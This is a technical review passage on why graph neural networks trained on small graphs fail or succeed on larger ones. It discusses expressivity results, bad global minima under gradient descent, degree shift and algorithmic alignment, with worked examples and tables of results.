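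For a sum GNN with enough units, an error of about 1 at $k = 500$ and $c \le 100$ is therefore a failure of learning. Rosenbluth and colleagues observe that the errors in practice were significantly higher than the theory implies.

The formula does suggest how inexpressivity could cause a trained network to fail. A sum GNN of this kind needs a new term for every new value of $c$, and fitting training graphs with $c \le 100$ doesn't require the terms beyond 100. The network with 100 terms fits the training data perfectly but outputs 100 for every larger $c$, a relative error of 0.9 at $c = 1000$. A mean GNN can fit the same data with a rule that has no such limit. An architecture without a solution for all sizes has to fit the training graphs with a function that fails at some larger size, and training doesn't favour functions that fail only far beyond the data.

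### Squaring the number of nodes

The 2024 experiments compared GPS, which uses self-attention, with a GNN that has a virtual node. The first target was $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Only the virtual-node network can express it, because the output of GPS grows at most in proportion to $n$ when features and node degrees are bounded.

Rosenbluth and colleagues trained both networks on 100,000 random graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, with an average degree between 1 and 5, and tested them on graphs of up to 200 nodes. Both had three layers, node vectors of length 256 and the same type of message-passing layer. GPS also received positional encodings based on the Laplacian.

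The virtual-node network predicted the square accurately up to 200 nodes. GPS had a low relative error up to 50 nodes, but its accuracy fell rapidly beyond that.

The theorem explains more here than it does for the stars, because it limits how fast the output of GPS can grow. Suppose GPS fits $n^2$ perfectly up to $n = 50$ and then continues in a straight line with the slope that the square has there. Its output is $100n - 2500$, and its relative error is

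$$\frac{n^2 - (100n - 2500)}{n^2} = \left(1 - \frac{50}{n}\right)^2.$$

This is about 3 per cent at 60 nodes, 25 per cent at 100 and 56 per cent at 200. The published plot's scale ends at 0.7, so the measured errors were probably of a similar size.

Even so, GPS did not have to fail as early as 51 nodes. It can count the nodes with a sum readout, and its final MLP can approximate $n^2$ with short straight pieces up to 200 or 2,000 nodes. But as with the stars, fitting the training data did not require any pieces beyond the sizes in that data.

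### A target built for self-attention

For the reverse comparison, Rosenbluth and colleagues used the function $h(G_{l,r})$ from their separation theorem, which GPS can express uniformly but a virtual-node network cannot. The graph $G_{l,r}$ has $l$ nodes of one type and $lr$ of another. They trained on 100,000 graphs with $l$ from 1 to 10 and $r$ from 1 to 5, and tested with $l$ and $r$ up to 50. The largest training graph had 60 nodes and the largest test graph 2,550. Unlike the graphs in the theorem, these had random edges, which the networks had to learn to ignore.

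For both networks, the average absolute error grew roughly linearly in $l$ and in $r$, but about half as fast for GPS as for the virtual-node network. Rosenbluth and colleagues considered this difference consistent with the theorem.

But the theorem cannot explain errors this large. A virtual-node network can output exactly $2n$, twice the number of nodes, which differs from $h$ by at most about 0.0065 over the whole test range. The plotted errors reach 0.1 or more, on a scale that ends at 0.4. So some virtual-node network is far more accurate on every test graph than the trained one was on the larger graphs. If the plot shows scaled-down values of $h$, the errors in the original units were even larger.

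The theorem also can't explain the errors because they increase with $r$, while the difference between $h$ and $2n$ shrinks. At $l = r = 50$, $h$ is about 5,100 and the difference is 0.00043. That is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 5,100 in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training neural networks. At $r = 50$, a network that outputs $2n$ would be wrong by 0.4 only if the graph had more than two million nodes.

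GPS can also output $2n$ if it has a sum readout, so the experiment in effect compared how precisely two networks had learned to count nodes. If the plot is in the units of $h$, a network that outputs $2.00016n$ has an error of about 0.4 on the largest test graph, and one that outputs $2.00008n$ has half that. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting weights. Rosenbluth and colleagues state how many random seeds they used for their benchmark runs, but not for these synthetic ones.

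Both networks therefore failed to learn something that their architectures can express. Rosenbluth concedes this for GPS in the thesis: "an expressive model - which exists - was not learned". Rosenbluth still attributes GPS's smaller error to expressivity, but the calculation does not support that attribution.

### Predicting failure and predicting success

The four targets give eight pairings of a target with an architecture. The table shows the largest training graph and the largest test graph for each target.

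| Target | Network | Uniformly expressive? | Nodes, training → test | Result beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ on stars | mean | yes | 101 → 1,001 | relative error below $10^{-4}$ |
| | sum | no | | relative error about 1 or more |
| $c$ on three-layer graphs | sum and mean | yes | 201 → 2,001 | relative error about $10^{-1}$ |
| | sum | no | | relative error about 1 or more |
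| $n^2$ | virtual node | yes | 50 → 200 | accurate |
| | GPS | no | | relative error rises rapidly |
| $h$ | GPS | yes | 60 → 2,550 | absolute error grows with $l$ and $r$ |
| | virtual node | no | | absolute error grows about twice as fast |

Three of the four inexpressive pairings failed clearly at four to ten times the training sizes. The exception was the virtual-node network on $h$. If the plot is in the units of $h$, its error of 0.4 on a target of 5,100 is less than 0.01 per cent, which most users would consider a success. Rosenbluth's statement that inexpressive architectures "always" show large errors would then be too strong.

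In the three clear failures, no network of the architecture achieves a small relative error at every size. The exception is $h$, for which the theorem rules out a small additive error but not a small relative one, and the formula $2n$ has a negligible relative error on all of these graphs. If expressivity is defined by relative error, the prediction of failure fits all four cases.

The second claim has weaker support. Two of the four expressive pairings succeeded, the combination of sum and mean succeeded only partly, and GPS did not learn the function $h$. In both successes, the architecture itself computes nearly all of the answer. The mean of identical values is already the answer on the stars, and summing the node count over all nodes gives $n^2$. These two results therefore cannot show whether a solution only had to exist or also had to be this easy to learn.

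The network that combines sum and mean is the most informative case, because it has to learn which of the two aggregations to use. Its relative error was roughly a tenth of the sum GNN's. This supports Rosenbluth's claim that expressive architectures generalise better, but not the stronger claim that training finds the solution whenever one exists.

The evidence is also narrow. All four targets come from inexpressivity proofs, which need extreme examples, and nearly all nodes in the graphs of those proofs are copies of one another. One research group designed all the experiments. The 2023 conference paper does not report how much the results varied between random seeds, and Rosenbluth's thesis describes the same runs in more detail without adding new ones. Further theory could supply other targets to test. For instance, Hauke et al. (2026) compare the expressive power of sum, mean and maximum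 in simpler networks and in networks that aggregate over the whole graph.

### Results on real data

Rosenbluth and colleagues also compared GPS and virtual nodes on six standard benchmarks. Four come from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, whose tasks are meant to depend on distant nodes. In two of these, the network labels image regions, and in the other two it predicts properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The remaining two benchmarks come from the Open Graph Benchmark. In one, the network names Python methods from their syntax trees, and in the other it predicts the biological activity of molecules. The table compares GPS with GatedGCN, a message-passing network, with and without a virtual node. Higher scores are better except in the fourth row, which shows an error.

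| Benchmark | GatedGCN | GatedGCN with virtual node | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP (image regions) | 0.3880 | 0.4477 | 0.4440 |
| COCO-SP (image regions) | 0.2922 | 0.3244 | 0.3884 |
| Peptides-func | 0.6765 | 0.6823 | 0.6534 |
| Peptides-struct (error) | 0.2477 | 0.2475 | 0.2509 |
| ogbg-code2 (method names) | 0.1606 | 0.1855 | 0.1894 |
| ogbg-molpcba (molecules) | 0.3066 | 0.3141 | 0.2907 |

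The virtual-node results are averages over four seeds for the first four benchmarks and ten for the other two. GPS is clearly ahead on COCO-SP, and the virtual node is ahead on the molecular benchmarks. On PascalVOC-SP, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The best network in the comparison on both peptide tasks was a plain graph convolutional network without global communication.

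Rosenbluth and colleagues see these mixed results as loosely consistent with their theorem that neither architecture can express everything the other can. This is weak support at best, since two good architectures will often each win on some of six datasets, regardless of what they can express. None of these benchmarks is designed to test on graphs larger than those in training. On five of the six, the virtual node also took the mean over all nodes instead of the sum. A virtual node that takes the mean cannot compute $n^2$ either, so those five benchmarks don't test the ability that separates virtual nodes from GPS in the experiment on squares.

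The later paper *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compares sum, mean and maximum aggregation on real data, using versions of the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common message-passing architecture. Its results fit the theory only in part, and it does not test size generalisation. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, the sum version reached an accuracy of 0.829, while the mean and maximum versions both fell to 0.373. We would expect this gap if the task requires counting neighbours, which neither mean nor maximum can do.

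On a wider group of datasets, however, average accuracy was 0.796 for sum, 0.783 for maximum and 0.534 for mean. Like mean, maximum discards the number of neighbours, so the inability to count cannot explain why mean did so much worse.

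## The case that training prefers solutions that fail on larger graphs

GPS can express the function $h$ at every size, but training did not find the weights for it. Yehudai and colleagues gave the first full account of how training can miss a solution that works at every size. They proved that some networks fit the small graphs perfectly and fail on the large ones. Their evidence that training tends to end at such networks is experimental.

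### What a GNN can tell about a node

Yehudai and colleagues describe local structure with $d$-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its feature. For $d \ge 1$, its $d$-pattern consists of its own $(d-1)$-pattern and, for each $(d-1)$-pattern, the number of neighbours that have it. If all features are 1, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours.

For example, take a triangle with nodes A, B and C, and attach a fourth node D to C:

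```
A
| \
|  C --- D
| /
B
```

| Node | 0-pattern | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | degree 2 | degree 2, neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| B | 1 | degree 2 | degree 2, neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| C | 1 | degree 3 | degree 3, neighbours of degree 1, 2 and 2 |
| D | 1 | degree 1 | degree 1, neighbour of degree 3 |

A and B are in equivalent positions, so they have the same pattern at every depth. A GNN with $d$ layers gives the same output to any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern, because $d$-patterns contain exactly the information that $d$ rounds of colour refinement extract.

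Suppose this is the only training graph and the test graph is a path of four nodes, which is no larger. The nodes on the path have degrees 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both degrees occur in the training graph, so none of the nodes is new to a one-layer network. All four are new to a two-layer network. The end nodes have degree 1 and a neighbour of degree 2, and the inner nodes have degree 2 and neighbours of degrees 1 and 2. Neither combination occurs in the table.

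### Perfect on small graphs, arbitrarily wrong on large ones

Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of $d$-patterns, some GNN gives each pattern whatever output we choose, independently of the others. This is easy to see for $d = 1$ when all features are 1. The first layer adds up the neighbours' 1s, which gives each node its degree $k$. Three ReLU units then form a spike,

$$s_j(k) = \max(0, k-j+1) - 2\max(0, k-j) + \max(0, k-j-1),$$

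which is 1 at $k = j$ and 0 at every other whole number. The sum $\sum_j y_j\, s_j(k)$ equals $y_j$ at every node of degree $j$, and the numbers $y_j$ are ours to choose. For larger $d$, the network must first turn the counts of its neighbours' patterns into a number that identifies the node's own pattern. The general construction takes $d + 2$ layers.

Suppose that a $d$-layer GNN solves some task on all the graphs in question, and that every large graph has a node whose $d$-pattern occurs in no training graph. We can give each node an extra coordinate that is 0 if its $d$-pattern occurs in a training graph and one million if it doesn't, and add the sum of this coordinate over all nodes to the network's answer. The training loss is still zero, but the answer on every large graph is now too high by at least a million.

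A bad global minimum is a solution that minimises the training loss but fails outside the training data. Yehudai and colleagues show that one exists for every graph regression task that a $d$-layer GNN can solve, as long as the architecture allows up to $d + 3$ layers and the training and test distributions each contain finitely many graphs.

They also prove a version for tasks with one label per node, in which the new patterns can appear in training as long as they are rare. If certain patterns make up just under 1 per cent of the nodes in small graphs and 60 per cent in large ones, some network mislabels less than 1 per cent of the nodes in the small graphs and 60 per cent in the large ones.

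The proofs compare two collections of graphs and do not depend on one containing larger graphs. When the network returns a single value for the whole graph, bad minima can also arise without new patterns. For example, in graphs without edges and with all features 1, every node has the same pattern at every size, but the earlier node-counting network, $n - \max(0, n - 50)$, still fails beyond 50 nodes. Its error arises after the readout, when the sum over nodes exceeds the range seen in training.

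### Counting edges

A simpler network shows how gradient descent arrives at a wrong solution. Consider a one-layer GNN without ReLU or bias in which every feature is 1. It gives each node the value $a + b \cdot \deg(v)$, where $a$ multiplies the node's own feature and $b$ the sum of its neighbours' features. The degrees in a graph add up to $2|E|$, since every edge has two ends, so a sum readout returns

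$$a\,n + 2b\,|E|.$$

The task is to count the edges, and the right weights are $a = 0$ and $b = \tfrac12$. Suppose that all training graphs are 3-regular, meaning that every node has exactly three neighbours. Then $|E| = 1.5n$, and the loss is zero whenever

$$a + 3b = 1.5.$$

On every training graph, the gradient is a multiple of $(n, 2|E|) = n\,(1, 3)$. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights only along the direction $(1, 3)$, much as in the node-counting example. From $(0, 0)$ it reaches $(0.15, 0.45)$, and from $(1, 0)$ it reaches $(1.05, 0.15)$.

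Adam ends at a different point because it rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. Here one gradient is always three times the other, so after rescaling both weights take equal steps and move from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.375, 0.375)$.

| Start | Optimiser | Final $(a, b)$ | Output on 6-regular graphs (correct: $3n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | gradient descent | $(0.15, 0.45)$ | $2.85n$, 5% low |
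| $(1, 0)$ | gradient descent | $(1.05, 0.15)$ | $1.95n$, 35% low |
| $(0, 0)$ | Adam | $(0.375, 0.375)$ | $2.625n$, 12.5% low |

All three networks are exact on 3-regular graphs of any size. Their errors depend only on the degree. On $r$-regular graphs the output is $2b + 2a/r$ times the correct answer, so as $r$ grows, the first network's output approaches 10 per cent below the correct answer and the second's approaches 70 per cent below.

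Adding 4-regular graphs to the training set gives a second equation, $a + 4b = 2$, and only $a = 0$, $b = \tfrac12$ satisfies both. Larger 3-regular graphs would add no information. Wittig and colleagues base their guarantees on a much more general choice of training graphs.

In an appendix, Yehudai and colleagues prove the general result for this network. If the ratio of nodes to edges is the same in all training graphs, then with probability 1 gradient descent from a random start does not find the right weights. They also show that the right weights never have the smallest L2 norm among the weights that fit the training data. In the example, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.15, 0.45)$, which is also what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The right weights do have the smallest L1 norm when $2|E| > n$, which means the average degree is above 1.

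Whether L1 succeeds depends on the task. To count nodes instead of edges on every graph, the network needs $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, but fitting 3-regular graphs requires only $a + 3b = 1$. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is then $a = 0$, $b = \tfrac13$, which outputs twice the correct node count on 6-regular graphs.

In this example, gradient descent leaves one combination of the weights at its starting value because no training graph depends on it, and that value is almost certainly wrong. It has no tendency to increase the error on 6-regular graphs, so it is misleading to say that training "prefers" the wrong solution.

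### Learning from a teacher network

Edge counting involves two weights and no nonlinearity. To test larger networks, Yehudai and colleagues gave one GNN, the teacher, random weights and trained a second GNN, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Both networks had the same depth, between one and three layers, but the teacher's layers had width 32 and the student's 64. The student can therefore match the teacher exactly on graphs of every size by copying its weights and setting the rest of its own to zero.

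The training graphs were $G(n, p)$ random graphs with $n$ between 40 and 50 nodes and $p = 0.3$, where each possible edge is present independently with probability $p$. The student's loss on validation graphs of the same kind was close to zero. Yehudai and colleagues then tested it on graphs of up to 150 nodes, and in an appendix on graphs of up to 500.

With $p$ fixed at 0.3, the error grew with the size of the test graphs. Lowering $p$ to hold the expected degree constant kept the error low at the larger sizes too. At $p = 0.3$, a node in a 50-node graph has about 15 neighbours and almost never more than 27, while a node in a 150-node graph has 45 on average and nearly always more than 27. So with fixed $p$, practically every node in the larger graphs has an unseen 1-pattern, whereas with constant expected degree hardly any node does.

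Deeper students did worse, as expected from the theory. A node's $d$-pattern determines all its shallower patterns, so a node that is new to a one-layer network is also new to a three-layer network. The reverse is not always true, as the path of four nodes shows.

However, part of the growth in error could be an effect of scale. If degrees triple, a layer that sums over neighbours can produce values about three times as large, and three such layers about 27 times as large. The teacher's answers grow in the same way. The additive error would then increase even if the student's relative error stayed the same, most of all for deep networks.

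The experiment also shows that the theorem alone is a poor predictor of when a network fails. A node with 15 neighbours has millions of plausible 2-patterns, because each neighbour's degree can take many values. Unless the training set is enormous, most nodes in the validation graphs also have 2-patterns that are absent from it. The theorem permits any output on these, yet the validation loss was near zero. The student evidently generalises to new patterns that resemble the old ones, such as a node with 14 neighbours of roughly familiar degrees, but fails when the degrees lie far outside the training range.

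### Does gradient descent reach the bad solutions?

The theorem shows that a bad minimum exists, but this does not mean that training ends there. The same construction also gives networks that are right on every new pattern. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) therefore reports only that a mismatch in local structure can lead to poor global minima.

Experience with other neural networks seems to support the objection. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) observes that models trained from independent random starts tend to generalise about equally well, and that SGD appears to avoid bad minima in practice. To make SGD reach one, the experimenters had to construct a special starting point, which required only the unlabelled training data.

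But in that work, a "bad" minimum is one that does poorly on new data of the same kind as the training data. By that definition, Yehudai and colleagues' student also found a good minimum, since it did well on validation graphs. A tendency to avoid bad minima therefore need not help on graphs whose degrees are three times as large.

Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues answered the objection more directly in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023), by working out which solution gradient descent selects. They studied classification tasks in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features, not on the edges. A GNN can solve such a task by setting the weights it applies to each node's neighbours to zero.

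In one experiment, a GNN given edges from random graphs with $p = 0.5$ reached 94.5 per cent accuracy, while the same GNN without edges reached 97.5 per cent. The first network could have ignored the edges, but it learned larger weights for a node's neighbours than for the node itself.

For a one-layer linear GNN, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues derive the outcome exactly. Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ be the weights on a node's own features and $\mathbf{w}_2$ those on the sum over its neighbours. If all training graphs are $r$-regular and the network fits them perfectly, gradient descent converges to a solution with

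$$\mathbf{w}_2 = r\,\mathbf{w}_1.$$

The weights $(0.15, 0.45)$ from the edge-counting example have the same ratio, since $r = 3$ there. Training on edge counting reaches this ratio only from some starting points, but in classification the weights keep growing during training, so their starting values stop affecting the ratio.

With this solution, a node of degree $k$ contributes to the network's output with weight $1 + rk$, although the correct rule weights every node equally. On a regular test graph, all nodes have the same weight, and because that weight is positive, it cannot change the sign that determines the class. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that, given unlimited training data, a network trained on $r$-regular graphs has zero error on regular graphs of any other degree.

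The trouble starts when degrees differ within a graph. They trained on 5-regular graphs and tested on other kinds:

| Test graphs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10-regular and 15-regular | 100% |
| $G(n, p)$ with $p$ = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | 100% |
| preferential attachment, 3 edges per new node | 98.0% |
| preferential attachment, 15 edges per new node | 93.2% |
| stars | 75.9% |

Preferential attachment adds nodes to a graph one at a time and tends to connect each new node to nodes that already have many neighbours, so a few nodes end up with very high degree. A star is the extreme case. In a star with 20 leaves, the centre has weight $1 + 5 \cdot 20 = 101$ and each leaf has weight 6, so the centre's features often determine the answer.

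Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that more data of the same kind cannot always fix this. For some pairs of graph distributions, a linear GNN trained by gradient descent on unlimited data from the first has an error of at least one quarter on the second, even though the same edge-free rule labels both. In this setting, gradient descent is itself biased towards a solution that uses the edges. The theorem covers linear networks, so it supports Yehudai and colleagues' account of deeper ReLU networks only by analogy.

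### Size or degree?

A second objection is that the failures are real but come from the change in degree, not size. Yehudai and colleagues would largely agree, since their experiment separates the two. But the distinction matters for anyone who reads that a GNN "fails on larger graphs".

Two recent experiments nearly repeat the two halves of the teacher–student test on practical problems. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The training graphs had 100 nodes, and the edge probability was 0.1 in both training and testing. The better network's gap to the optimum rose from 0.6 per cent at 100 nodes to 2.5 per cent at 150 and 4.1 per cent at 200. The paper takes this as a sign of how hard it is to extrapolate in size. But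 the average degree also doubled, from about 10 to about 20, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of degree.

*Distance-Preserving Embeddings in Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* (2026) trained networks to compute node vectors that give lower bounds on the distance between two nodes. The training graphs had 25 to 3,200 nodes, the test graphs had 12,800, and the expected degree was held constant at 5 or 6. On the test graphs, networks trained on graphs of only 100 nodes, 128 times smaller, matched the accuracy of bounds from breadth-first search, a classical exact method for finding distances. Networks trained on still smaller graphs did worse, even though those graphs had the same average degree.

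A constant average degree is not enough if a few nodes have very many neighbours. In *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026) trained networks to predict how quantities such as infection levels change over time at each node of a graph. The training graphs had 64 nodes and the test graphs had up to 8,192. The degrees followed a power law whose exponent $\gamma$ controls how unequal they are. By a standard estimate, the largest degree grows like $n^{1/(\gamma - 1)}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, so between 64 and 8,192 nodes it rises about 5-fold for $\gamma = 3.9$ and about 80-fold for $\gamma = 2.1$.

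With $\gamma = 3.9$, the average error did not increase substantially with graph size for any of the five systems that Laber and colleagues simulated. With $\gamma = 2.1$, it increased for all of them except a model of epidemics. Laber and colleagues attribute the difference to the nodes with the most neighbours. In three of the systems, which describe gene regulation, population dynamics and brain activity, a node's value grows with its degree, so the network has to process values that never occurred in training. In the epidemic model, the values do not grow this way. An unseen degree is therefore harmful mainly when it pushes the numbers inside the network outside the range they had in training.

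Laber and colleagues also varied the degrees without changing the size. A network trained on 64-node graphs with $\gamma = 3.0$ did as well or better on graphs of the same size with more even degrees, and worse on those with less even degrees. This is good evidence that a shift in degree alone can cause failure. The networks had the same structure as the equations they were learning, which Laber and colleagues describe as a best case, so other architectures may do worse.

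Some results fit the account less well. *Going with the Flow* (2025) trains GNNs to estimate Banzhaf values, which measure each participant's influence in a cooperative game. Transfer worsened as the gap in size grew, which agrees with Yehudai and colleagues. Networks trained on 20 nodes did worse at 100 nodes than networks trained on 50. However, the most reliable network transferred best between sizes on the densest graphs ($p = 1.0$), where a change in size alters the degrees most. Transfer from small to large graphs also worked better than from large to small. A measure of mismatch between the two sets of patterns would not predict this asymmetry if it treated both directions alike.

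*When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) changed the training data step by step so that its local structure more closely matched that of the test data. The training error stayed near zero throughout, but the test error fell and then rose, even though the mismatch kept shrinking. Similar local structure, at least as measured here, is therefore not enough for good results. Adding 1 per cent of synthetic graphs of twice the average size reduced the test error most where the gap in size was largest.

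Failures on larger graphs can also be mild. In *The Structure Gap* (2026), four-layer GNNs learned to decide whether a path connects two given nodes. Trained on graphs with 8 nodes, they were right in 99.97 per cent of cases at that size and 95.48 per cent at 24 nodes. Eight-layer networks reached 96.03 per cent at 24 nodes, but the difference between the two depths was well within the variation between runs.

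### Structure that message passing cannot see

Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, object that $d$-patterns do not capture an important difference well. In the molecules and proteins they examined, large graphs have longer cycles than small ones. They also note that some studies of size generalisation report good transfer and others poor, and they attribute this to differences in application and in assumptions about how large graphs differ from small ones.

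Li and colleagues' evidence comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how information spreads through a graph. By this measure, graphs of different sizes were 2.6 to 3.1 times as far apart as graphs of similar size. When the researchers inserted nodes into the small graphs' cycles to make the cycles as long as those in the large graphs, this excess distance shrank by 31 to 41 percentage points. Giving the networks information about cycles raised their F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 8 per cent on test graphs 2 to 10 times larger than the training graphs.

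This result is compatible with the theorem about $d$-patterns. An ordinary GNN's node vectors depend only on $d$-patterns, so a change in the cycles can affect them only if some pattern changes too. If the correct answer depends on cycles, a network can predict it only from patterns that happen to occur with those cycles, and that relationship may be different in large graphs. No message-passing network is then right at every size, so the failure is not due to which global minimum training finds.

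Triangle counting in *GraphUniverse* seems to be a case where training prefers a solution that fails on larger graphs. Three architectures learned the task on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes. GPS kept its accuracy on graphs of up to 700 nodes, and neural sheaf diffusion did so up to 400 nodes but ran out of memory on the largest graphs. GIN, the most conventional of the three, failed on larger graphs. The generator controls average degree separately from size, so a rise in average degree is not an obvious explanation for GIN's failure.

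A short calculation suggests another one. In a plain random graph with average degree $d$, the expected number of triangles is about $d^3/6$, whatever the number of nodes. A network with a sum readout adds up similar values from every node, so its total grows in proportion to $n$ unless the final MLP corrects for size. Without that correction, a rule that fits graphs of 125 nodes would give five times too many triangles on graphs of 625. In the same benchmark, performance fell by only about 2 per cent on the larger graphs when the task was to label each node with its community.

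### Real graphs and a pretraining task

Yehudai and colleagues also tested their account on real datasets of social and biological networks, training on the smaller graphs in each. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent on other small graphs and 63.5 per cent on large ones. Some of this drop may occur because large graphs are harder to classify, even for a model trained on them.

To reduce the drop, they proposed a pretraining task that teaches the network about patterns in large graphs without needing the correct answers for those graphs. For each node, they built a pattern tree of depth $d$, with the node as the root, its neighbours on the next level, their neighbours on the level after that, and so on. The network must predict how many nodes with each feature appear on each level.

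In the four-node example, the tree for D has D at the root, C on the next level, and A, B and D on the last, so the target counts are 1, 1, 3. For A they are 1, 2, 5. A computer can compute these counts for any graph, so pretraining can use large graphs that have no labels. The network then learns the actual task from small labelled graphs.

This raised average accuracy on the large graphs to 67.5 per cent, recovering 4 of the 6.5 points. The improvement would be expected if unfamiliar patterns caused much of the drop in accuracy, but it could also have other causes, since pretraining shows the network more graphs. Pretraining also doesn't remove the bad global minima, because the labels still come only from small graphs, and a network that represents a new pattern accurately can still attach the wrong answer to it.

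## The case that generalisation depends on how closely the architecture follows the computation

Yehudai and colleagues showed that training on small graphs can leave a network's answers on large graphs undetermined. Those answers still depend on how the network's parts behave when they receive numbers larger than any in training. According to the third position, a GNN works on larger graphs if its architecture already carries out the hard parts of the computation and leaves only simple parts to learn.

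### What an MLP does outside its training range

Suppose we train a ReLU MLP to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and then evaluate it at 10. The network's output consists of straight pieces, and training arranges the bends between 0 and 1 so that the pieces follow the curve. It has no such influence beyond 1. A ReLU unit that switches on only beyond 1 outputs 0 on every training input, so it gets no gradient and keeps its random starting weights. A unit that switches off beyond 1 looks linear on all the training data. If these accidental bends are small, the network continues with the slope it has at 1, which is about 2:

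$$f(10) \approx 1 + 2 \cdot 9 = 19.$$

The network would need a slope of 11 to reach the correct answer, 100, in a straight line, but more training data between 0 and 1 only brings the slope closer to 2.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a general version for two-layer ReLU MLPs. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is extremely wide and gradient descent barely moves each weight from its starting value. Along any direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. Every finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along such a direction because it has finitely many linear pieces, but the theorem adds a rate. In experiments with ordinary MLPs, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99, which suggests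 that the change happens quickly.

A straight continuation is correct if the target is linear. The same work proves that, with enough data, the MLP learns a linear target everywhere, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Other activation functions limit extrapolation in a similar way. An MLP with tanh units extrapolates well when the target is tanh, but not when it is another function.

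### Algorithmic alignment

A GNN contains several MLPs, but it also contains sums, maxima or minima that it does not have to learn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, built a theory of generalisation on this division of labour. Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node by repeating the update

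$$d_k(u) = \min_{v \in N(u)} \big(d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big).$$

Here $w(v,u)$ is the length of an edge, $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to $u$ in at most $k$ steps, and each node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. A GNN layer with minimum aggregation has almost the same form:

$$h_u^{(k)} = \min_{v \in N(u)} \text{MLP}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}, h_v^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\big).$$

The two match exactly if the MLP learns to add two numbers. For example, if $u$ has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, and the connecting edges have lengths 4 and 1, the MLP produces 7 and 6, and the aggregation returns the smaller, 6.

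With sum aggregation, the same MLP would give 13. To recover the minimum, the MLPs must encode each candidate so that the smallest can be identified from the sum. The columns of cells that sum GNNs can use to approximate a maximum would do this, but only for a fixed range of values, which distances in larger graphs can exceed. A single MLP that reads the whole graph has an even harder task, because it must learn the entire loop.

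Xu and colleagues define alignment by the number of training examples that the parts need. Call the MLPs in a network its modules, and suppose there are $n$ of them. The functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ generate the target if the network computes the target once each module is replaced by its function. The network then aligns with the target at value $M$ if

$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \varepsilon, \delta) \le M,$$

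where $C(f_i, \varepsilon, \delta)$ is the number of examples from which a module learns $f_i$ with an error below $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. A small $M$ means good alignment.

Under some simplifying assumptions, $M$ examples are then enough for the whole network. The strongest assumption is that the modules train one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels. If the target is the sum of $(X_i - X_j)^2$ over all pairs of $\ell$ objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for an MLP than for a GNN by a factor of order $\ell^2$, because the GNN learns one term and reuses it. Xu and colleagues also trained whole networks without intermediate labels, and the results followed the same pattern.

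This theory does not cover size generalisation, because it assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A module may need few examples to learn $x^2$ between 0 and 1 and still be inaccurate at 10. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* therefore proposes a stricter condition, linear algorithmic alignment, which requires that the network could still compute the target if *linear* functions replaced all its MLPs. The hypothesis is that, under this condition, there is some training set from which gradient descent learns the target to any desired accuracy.

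The words "some training set" matter because the network for counting edges went wrong when every training graph was 3-regular, even though it has only linear parts.

### Maximum degree and shortest paths

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* tests the hypothesis on two tasks. In one, the network must output the largest degree in the graph. Each node gets its degree by summing its neighbours' 1s, so the only non-linear step is the maximum over all nodes, which a maximum readout computes. In the other, the network must find shortest paths. The test graphs differed from the training graphs in size, structure, edge weights and node features. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the correct answer.

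| Task | Aggregation | Graphs like those in training | Graphs outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | sum readout | 6.5 | 70.6 |
| | maximum readout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest path | sum | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| | minimum | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The sum networks were tolerable on familiar graphs, so a test on those alone would have understated the difference.

The non-linear step can also go into the input features. A third experiment trained GNNs to predict the velocities of objects that attract each other by gravity. The force depends on the inverse cube of the distance, multiplied by the vector between the objects, and an MLP cannot extrapolate such a function. The experimenters computed this term in advance from the network's existing inputs and supplied it as an edge feature. This reduced the error from 11.0 to 1.5 per cent at unseen distances and from 6.3 to 1.1 per cent at unseen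 masses.

For maximum degree, there is also a theorem about which training graphs are sufficient. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the largest and smallest degree in a graph, and let $N^{\max}$ and $N^{\min}$ be the numbers of nodes that have them. In the neural tangent kernel regime, a one-layer GNN with a maximum readout learns the maximum degree if all nodes have the same feature and the vectors

$$\big(g,\; g',\; g N^{\max},\; g' N^{\min}\big)$$

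of the training graphs span all four dimensions. Paths do not satisfy this condition. A path with $n \ge 3$ nodes gives $(2, 1, 2(n-2), 2)$, and such vectors span only two dimensions however many paths we use.

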